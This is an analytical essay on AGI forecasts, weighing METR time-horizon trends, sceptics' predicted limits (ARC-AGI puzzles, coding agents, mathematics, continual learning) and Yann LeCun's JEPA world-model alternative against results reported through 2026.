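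The people METR times are new to the code they work on. An engineer who knows a project might finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. A horizon of one working month therefore represents less than a month of work for an experienced employee. If familiarity speeds up work by the same factor on tasks of every length, it changes the level of the trend but not its slope, though familiarity probably matters more on longer projects. On the other hand, Kokotajlo suspects that METR used more skilled people for the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent growth in the horizon.

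Fifty per cent reliability is too low for most jobs. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and that it expects the same at higher levels. This supports using a similar doubling time for higher reliability, but the tasks a system can complete that reliably are much shorter. If a system's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's curve implies that a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR hasn't measured 99% reliability, because doing so would require many more very short tasks. However, a programmer can test code and try again, so a company could automate a good deal of coding with a system that often fails on the first attempt.

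### If existing methods stop short

The AI Futures Model has no explicit term for the chance that existing methods never produce human-level AI. Kokotajlo wonders whether to give new paradigms some probability each year of changing the slope, but the model he used doesn't. The possibility enters the forecast only through the wide spread of the simulations and the authors' judgement afterwards. Lifland, for example, moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, but for general reasons, such as unknown errors in the model. His 10% chance of a date after 2085 therefore isn't an estimate of the chance that existing methods will fail.

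The authors still disagree about the tail of the forecast. In August their medians were about two years apart, but Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. Both forecasts also depend on the trend lasting. The authors' rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, a trend that began in 2019 had about seven years left in December 2025, but many of their simulations run well beyond those seven years.

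Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most talk of the limits of existing methods, because deep learning had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. His two exceptions were continual learning and data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. He thought AI might have covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level in both, but he also found it plausible that it would reach that level in both within a few years.

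He doubts that AI research has to wait for better data efficiency or continual learning. A company could compensate for poor data efficiency by learning from all the copies of a system that its customers use. It could compensate for weak continual learning by giving systems large stores of files, updating their weights regularly, and building new training exercises quickly. If such systems automated most AI research, he expects they would find the missing methods soon afterwards.

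If he is right, the chance that a replacement arrives in time (*r*) would be high even if the chance that existing methods suffice (*s*) were low. Someone who thinks that choosing good experiments requires continual learning would not accept that such systems could automate most AI research. METR's evaluation-design test gives that objection some support. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, even though the model was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers.

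## Limits said to require new methods, and what happened to them

Kokotajlo's view that deep learning keeps overcoming its supposed limits can be checked wherever a sceptic named a test or a date. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, made unusually specific predictions in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He expected that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. He thought reinforcement learning would not carry over to work that is hard to check, longer reasoning would probably not "solve" mathematics, and LLMs would not produce broadly capable agents. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. He said he would be most troubled if AI did solve mathematics, because the rest of his predictions might then no longer hold.

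### Novel puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, distinguishes skill, the ability to handle familiar problems, from intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar ones. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. A system trained on enough examples can show great skill with little intelligence, so researchers can't use ordinary exams to distinguish the two.

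In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has puzzles that combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the number people need the first time they play. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

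LLMs did very badly on the first version for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. On the later versions, scores also started low but rose faster. The table draws on The Decoder; ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests; Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; and Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

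| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, the winning competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

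Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization", a narrower claim than "deep learning has hit a wall". The first row of the table supports him, since GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of its time and solved nothing. The gains came from models that reason before answering and from what Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call refinement loops. In these loops, a system proposes a solution, tests it on the puzzle's examples and uses the errors to revise it.

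A second prediction, by Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop, did worse. In December 2025 he wrote that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would probably require new ideas. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed it.

### What the games were measuring

Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in graph theory, so its low score on simple games puzzled its makers. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense that reasoning when it grew too long.

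Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the harness's benefit, because the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score, but that can't account for most of the 82-point rise.

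The models improved as well. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.78% two months earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, and it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, apparently without being prompted to.

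Some of the earlier gains may have come from training on ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although it had received only numbers and hadn't been told which colour each one represented. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize believes this helped but can't say how much. The official ARC-AGI-3 score is based on hidden games, so models can't memorise them, but they could still train on similar ones.

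Chollet is still pursuing a different design, in which a system writes a small program for each new problem and adds the reusable parts to a growing library, so that later problems need less work. He founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build it. In mid-2024, before o3, he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. The remark is still quoted, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated it in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

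ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Most people don't find it easy to invent things, so if the new test is hard for them too, AI could fail it and still meet his criterion.

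### Useful agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take about a decade to work properly. He thought they lacked continual learning, among other things. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

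Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, credits the change to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Tens of thousands of programmers found that month and the next that they could leave it to work alone on a substantial project. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been "literally no progress" on continual learning or world models, which people had said useful agents needed. The best explanation he had found was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to go wrong at any one step.

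Small gains of that kind can look like a breakthrough. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Reducing the error rate at each step from just 2% to 0.1% raises an agent's success rate from 13% to 90%, which turns it from a nuisance into a useful assistant. Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, which the table doesn't account for. But the table shows how someone who watched agents fail repeatedly could reasonably but wrongly infer that they lacked some basic ability.

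Wiblin says Karpathy "completely reversed his view". That goes further than the quotation, which is about programming. Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for agents that could do an employee's work in general, and a person can be astonished by coding agents and still think general ones are years away. Coding also has two advantages that most jobs lack, since a program can check much of the work and AI companies made it their first priority. In July 2026, Wiblin still found AI struggling to run a business.

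Ruthenis wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex. That was a fair description in March 2025 but had become a poor one by December. His forecast that LLMs would not lead to agents of broad scope has not yet been settled.

### Original mathematics

Ruthenis had staked most on mathematics, and the results of autumn 2026 went against him. One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be true together, where each is a simple logical condition on three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. This growth was unavoidable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which a large body of work on the difficulty of other problems assumed.

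To refute the hypothesis, somebody had to find an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. A hypothetical running time of 2^√*n* would be enough. For 100 variables, that is about a thousand steps instead of 10^30.

OpenAI and Anthropic released refutations in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a month later, was more collaborative. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

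The 3-SAT result is stronger evidence than the Riemann proof that existing methods can produce new ideas, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. A sceptic can attribute the conceptual part of the Riemann proof to Alpöge. Nobody supplied the core idea of the 3-SAT algorithm, and it contradicted an assumption that specialists had built on for decades. Sarma and colleagues describe an argument that LLMs could not help find their own replacement because they can't make conceptual leaps. The 3-SAT result weakens that argument too.

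Solving these two problems weakens the argument but does not refute it. Both problems had an exact statement, and a computer can check every line of a proof. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team made the same distinction, describing AI as able to work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. A researcher looking for a better learning algorithm has no exact statement to start from and may need months of experiments to find out whether an idea works. Ruthenis's other claim, that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond what is easy to check, therefore holds up better than one might expect. He might still see the mathematical results as damaging, since he said that solved mathematics could invalidate everything else on his list.

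### Continual learning

Patel made the best-known case for continual learning as the bottleneck in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, while an LLM starts each session as it started the last. He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has also never played. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

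Dario Amodei was more optimistic, saying on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that AI companies had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also doubted they needed to, because broad training combined with a very long working memory might be enough for most purposes.

By December 2026 AI systems had become much better at leaving notes, which Patel had said wouldn't work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agents try a few moves at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. They then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up and is reset. The agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, although the network was not trained on the test games. The winners of the competition's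 paper prize similarly gave the model a full record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

Whether this counts as continual learning is partly a matter of definition. The notes last, and writing them doesn't damage earlier skills. But playing the game doesn't change the network, and anything learned has to be written down as words or code. That is enough for a game with a few clear rules. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test for the kind of learning Patel had in mind, such as an employee's feel for a client or an editor's sense of what suits a publication, which people pick up over months and often can't write down.

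The limit still stands in Patel's sense. Amodei's forecast runs until early 2028, and Wiblin had seen no progress towards it by July. But Patel's claim about how much depends on overcoming the limit is now weaker, because coding agents and AI mathematics both advanced a long way while it remained.

### Marcus and Sutskever

Gary Marcus argued in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that the trends linking bigger models to better performance were observations, not laws of nature, and might not last. The title has proved to be a poor forecast about deep learning.

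Marcus's recommendation, to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, has done better. In July 2025 he argued that models such as o3 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code, and code is symbols. The puzzle results fit this. Zeng and colleagues' harness works by turning games into programs. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, the pair scored 31.5%, better than either alone. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

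But Marcus had expected people would have to build the symbolic part. Instead, LLMs learned to write the symbols themselves, and engineers connected them to an ordinary computer that could run the result. He was right that symbols were needed, but he overestimated how much of the existing approach would have to be replaced.

Marcus's views on AGI itself haven't softened. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of raising his standard for AGI, because he had helped write a definition and then pointed to ten harder requirements from a bet. Those requirements appear to come from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on what AI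 would do by the end of 2027. If so, the bet is older than the definition, so Marcus didn't raise his standard afterwards.

Forrester is right that some of the ten tasks are well beyond an ordinary person, such as writing Pulitzer-level books and making Nobel-level discoveries. Others now look close to being achieved, including learning a new video game within hours and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

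The claims of Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, are harder to score. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He didn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He estimated that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

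The interview came out in the same week as Opus 4.5, and many people took it as a prediction of a stall. Sutskever corrected them within days, writing that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would continue to be missing. Everything that happened in 2026 is compatible with that. His claim is more careful than Marcus's, so no run of good benchmark results could refute it. Evidence against it would have to come from a system that was built on existing methods and learned a new job about as fast as a person.

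### Extension or new paradigm

Much of the argument over who was right depends on how to classify reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the technique behind models that reason. It is an extension of existing methods in that it keeps the transformer, pretraining and the basic procedure for adjusting weights, and reinforcement learning itself is decades old. But its effects could make it a new paradigm. Knoop wrote in 2025 that the invention of reasoning systems rivalled that of the transformer. Wiblin cites an Epoch AI index that blends 40 benchmarks and rose two to three times faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, although other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change.

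Forecasts depend less on whether a method counts as a new paradigm than on how long it takes to arrive. Someone who said in 2022 that pretraining alone would never produce good reasoning, and that AI therefore needed a new paradigm, was right in the broad sense of the word. But the new paradigm arrived in about two years, ran on existing chips and started from existing models. In terms of the earlier formula, forecasters should have combined a low chance that the methods of 2022 would suffice (*s*) with a high chance of a timely replacement (*r*). Most people who predicted that progress would stall did not combine the two.

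The "different approach" Ruthenis expected is broad enough to include both a completely new design and "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If a slight tweak would do, his prediction that the current paradigm will fail is compatible with AGI arriving next year from a model most people would call an LLM.

A stricter test is what developers would have to discard. Continual learning would extend existing methods if a company achieved it by retraining an LLM every night on the day's work, but would replace them if it needed a learning rule that made pretraining unnecessary. Puzzle results provide a little evidence that existing methods can be replaced. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, roughly what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored a year before. But Frieder's LLM agents scored 87.22% on the same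 leaderboard.

### Which limits get tested

AI has overcome two of the four limits, novel puzzles and original mathematics. It has partly overcome a third, with useful agents in programming, but has not overcome the fourth, continual learning. If we count this generously as three successes in four, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 4/6 chance of overcoming the next limit. If it must overcome three more to reach human level, the chance that it overcomes all of them is 4/6 × 5/7 × 6/8, or 36%. Even an impressive record against individual limits is therefore weaker evidence that AI will overcome all the remaining limits than that it will overcome the next one.

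The record is probably also biased toward limits that can be tested. People can only announce that a limit has been overcome if there is a test for it, and a test gives developers something to train on. ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million in 2026, and by the end of 2025 four leading companies were reporting their ARC scores when they released models. Nobody offers a prize for an editor's sense of what suits a publication. The remaining limits may be the ones that are hard to measure, in which case past successes are a poor guide to whether they will be overcome.

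Sceptics also have a selection problem, since each could have named a different obstacle, and most of the obstacles they named that had a clear test have been overcome. Optimists' forecasts have also run late. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In mid-2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code.

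Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the progress came from scale. Wiblin infers that scaling and reinforcement learning worked again from the absence of any announced alternative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would be true whether the company had enlarged its training run or discovered something new.

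Frieder's system is more open to inspection, and he found "no silver bullet" in it, only many design and training choices that each helped. But it starts from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose abilities came from someone else's training run. If the large companies have been adding a new idea every few months, then anyone who forecasts by extending the trend in computing power is also implicitly predicting that new ideas will keep coming.

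## LeCun's proposal to replace language models with world models

Yann LeCun considers LLMs useful but doubts that any number of new ideas added to them will produce human-level AI. He thinks text prediction is the wrong foundation and that human-level AI needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes possible actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module rates the predicted results, a short-term memory keeps track of them, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

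LeCun proposes only a partial restart. He would drop text prediction as the task from which a system learns most of what it knows, but he would keep neural networks, the usual way of adjusting their weights, and a first stage of training on huge amounts of recorded data. The largest systems built on his plan also use transformers, so they branch off after 2017 on Alexander's evolutionary tree.

The two designs also overlap. An LLM can be described as a very limited world model whose situation is the text so far and whose only possible action is to add another token. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that LLMs may learn how an environment works without explicit training in world modelling. Its example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. LLMs clearly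 learn something about the world in this way, so LeCun needs to show that they learn too little.

### From two encodings to a plan

The world model in LeCun's design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent an input. A JEPA encodes two parts of an input, such as the visible and hidden parts of a video, and learns to predict one encoding from the other without having to reproduce the hidden part itself.

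The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built at Meta with LeCun. To train it, they cut each video into patches and removed some. An encoder turned the remaining patches into encodings, and a predictor used these to estimate the encodings of the missing patches. A second encoder computed the missing patches' encodings from the complete video, and training reduced the difference between these and the predictor's estimates.

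Comparing encodings instead of pixels lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict. A model that has to draw the next video frame must draw every leaf on a tree in the background, even if only the path of the object moving in front of it is fairly predictable. Unpredictability is less of a problem in text, because an LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* compares ignoring unpredictable details to aerodynamics, where engineers calculate the flow of air around a plane without following each molecule.

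To control a robot, the model must also take actions into account. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version of the training objective. If *o* is the current observation, *a* the action taken and *o′* the next observation, and if *E* is the encoder and *P* the predictor, training minimises

‖*P*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*o′*)‖² + λ*R*(*E*)

The first term is the prediction error. Minimising it alone can cause collapse, where the encoder gives every observation the same encoding, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. The second term prevents this by penalising encodings that aren't spread out, and λ sets the size of the penalty. V-JEPA 2 instead uses a slowly updated average of the first encoder as its second encoder. The training algorithm never adjusts that average directly to make the predictions easier.

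The system plans by searching. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position, and the encoder encodes it. The planner tests many possible actions in the world model, keeps those whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal's, generates similar ones, and repeats. The robot performs the first action of the best plan, takes another picture, and plans again.

LeCun thinks LLMs lack this ability. In *AI for the Real World*, he says they can't "really search for an answer" and calls chain of thought a very inefficient approximation of reasoning. Yet in Zeng and colleagues' harness, an LLM wrote game programs and planned with them. That amounts to a world model with search, although the LLM wrote the model in code instead of learning it from video.

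### Cups and boxes

Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded positions. The recordings included failures, and nobody had labelled the tasks or scored the results. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

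The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems. Octo, which learns to copy demonstrations, had trained on over a million recorded robot movements, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos, which predicts the future by generating video, had trained on 20 million hours of video. The team trained both Octo and Cosmos further on the same collection of robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
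|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, but a gap of 80% to 0% is too large to be luck. The comparison with Cosmos matters more for LeCun's argument, because it tests predicting encodings against predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, and Cosmos took four minutes on the same chip. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as a roughly fifteenfold advantage. That understates it, because V-JEPA 2-AC also tested ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. However, Assran and colleagues believed that nobody had reported using Cosmos to control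 a robot before, so a more experienced team might have got better results from it.

People also helped the robot plan. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. Without those pictures, the search would have been far larger, since even ten options at each step would give 10^18 possible 18-step plans. The model's errors also accumulate, because it feeds each prediction back in to make the next one, much as an LLM does with its own text. In the 2022 paper, LeCun called for planning at several levels of detail, with the system working out the intermediate goals itself, but here people supplied them.

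In a separate test, V-JEPA 2 outperformed the previous best system, which used a language model, at predicting what people in cooking videos would do one second later. The smallest version of V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7 on a measure of how often the right action was among its top five predictions. The earlier system, with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6. This is good evidence that training on video teaches some things more efficiently than training mostly on text, but only for predictions about kitchens one second ahead. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

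LeCun's approach also benefits from scaling. Enlarging V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average score on six action and object recognition tests by 1.5 points, and training on eleven times as many videos added another point.

### Smaller models and missing parts

The main advance of 2026 was making JEPAs easier to train. *LeWorldModel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, appeared in March. According to Cuth's *Inside LeWorldModel* (2026), the model has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics chip and plans 48 times faster than its closest rival based on a large pretrained model. Earlier JEPAs needed various tricks to prevent collapse, and some had training objectives with seven terms. LeWorldModel needs only the two terms in the formula above. It represents each frame with 192 numbers, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses about 360,000. The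 small encoding makes planning fast, but nobody yet knows whether 192 numbers are enough to represent a complex scene such as a cluttered kitchen.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) considered a setting where a few hidden variables, such as the positions of some objects, determine everything a camera sees. They proved that under certain conditions this type of JEPA recovers those variables, apart from a linear rescaling and mixing. The conditions include that the rules for how the variables change stay the same over time and that chance enters only as added noise. A street full of drivers reacting to each other probably doesn't meet them. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle that spring also showed that current JEPA models are brittle.

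Other researchers are working on the gaps that V-JEPA 2 left. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* plans with whole skills instead of single movements, which shortens long plans. *JEPA Dots* (2026) lets people give the robot its goal in words instead of pictures. Uncertainty has proved harder to handle. A basic JEPA predicts one future, even when a ball could roll either way. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that represents several possible futures, but its developers had tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

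In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study that compares a JEPA-style approach with LLMs more directly. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* that a small model given good data represented the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. That supports LeCun's view that size can't make up for the wrong training. But representing the world well is only one part of his 2022 design, and the study doesn't show that a small model could do the work LLMs now do.

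JEPA may also become a component of the systems LeCun wants to replace. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's encodings track a robot arm and the objects around it more precisely than those of two widely used image encoders. It proposed using V-JEPA 2's encodings in robot models built on language models. Assran and colleagues themselves connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, and the combination set records for its size on several video question-answering tests.

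### Counting a child's data

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs compares their training data with what a small child sees. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Yang, 2026) reports the version LeCun gave in a recent interview. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

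The table shows the calculations from his figures and adds the two video-trained systems from the robot experiment, assuming they received visual data at the same rate as a child.

| Learner | Calculation | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 |
| Four-year-old, by sight | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 million hours at the child's rate | 7,200 |
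| Cosmos | 20 million hours at the child's rate | 144,000 |

The first two rows differ by less than a factor of two, so the child's advantage over an LLM can't come from the amount of data alone. The last two rows are harder for LeCun to explain. By his measure, V-JEPA 2 has seen over 60 times as much data as a four-year-old, but it grasps a box only a quarter of the time. Cosmos has seen 1,250 times as much and couldn't pick up a cup. A child must be learning more from each hour, perhaps because children choose what to look at and handle things themselves.

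Bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. Each frame of a video is nearly identical to the one before, so compression can greatly shrink video files with little visible loss. Text holds much more useful information per byte. A page on how to treat a burn takes up about as many bytes as a thousandth of a second of a child's vision.

People who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they reach full human intelligence. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that intelligence needs contact with the world, but he would have to abandon the calculation, which counts only sight.

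The conclusion now applies to few leading systems, because developers also train them on images, audio and video. LeCun can still object to the training objective these systems use to learn from that material, but the data argument doesn't favour JEPA over any other way of learning from video.

The argument is more persuasive as a point about the supply of data. TeamDay notes that all the text on the internet comes to 10^14 bytes, the same as about 15,000 hours of video, which people upload to YouTube in half an hour. If text is running out, video is the obvious place to look for more data. LeCun's competitors also see video as a source of training data. Embo (2026), a robotics company that raised $110 million in November, plans to train its models by predicting internet video, and some of its staff worked on Cosmos.

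### Robots, cars and cats

LeCun's other evidence is that AI does better with language than with physical objects. According to ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do a task without being trained for it, and that nobody has built a level 5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could. He said any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He accepted that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, but said this was because those subjects are more predictable than the real world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he told a Paris audience in July that machines can't yet do what a ten-year-old can do, "or even what a cat can do".

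LeCun is right about the weakness of today's robots. On 5 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* listed π0.5, a well-known model from Physical Intelligence, at 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a test for robot models. Another company's compressed version of the model scored 30.8%. Embo writes that today's robots "often get confused and break down" when they meet new objects or situations.

Driving is a more mixed case. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within approved areas, so they fall short of level 5. The comparison with a teenager also leaves out the sixteen or so years of seeing and moving that come before the first driving lesson. LeCun would say that this is his point, because people build their world models during those years.

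But neither case shows that LLMs are the problem, because driverless taxis were on the road before LLMs became popular, and engineers have tried many methods on robots, including JEPA. The failures show that the physical world is hard for every existing method. They would favour LeCun's method only if a JEPA system succeeded where other methods fail, and the two-laboratory experiment is the clearest case of that so far.

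LeCun also told the Paris audience that the whole idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world". That is too strong, because Runway's open-weight model *Praxis-1* builds on the company's video-generation training to control real robots. Pixel prediction may still turn out to be slower or less reliable, as it was with Cosmos.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's dates

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years there, to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, the company was incorporated in Paris in December and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the health technology company Nabla, is chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Nabla will get first access to AMI's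 models for use in health care.

AMI has published little that anyone could test. FutureSearch found theory papers but no product, demonstration or model weights. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta before AMI existed, and LeWorldModel came mainly from university researchers. In September Michael Rabbat, a co-author of V-JEPA 2 who is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

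FutureSearch's median date for a first public release is March 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to June 2030. It gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. That would require AMI to release a system by then and have it tested against LLMs rather than other world models, so the 21% isn't the chance that LeCun is right. LeBrun may not want that comparison, since he describes world models as complementary to LLMs.

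LeCun is less conciliatory. In April 2026 he said that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human level, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In the formula for combining the two routes, he puts *s*, the chance that existing methods suffice, close to zero, so his forecast depends almost entirely on *r*, the chance that a replacement arrives in time.

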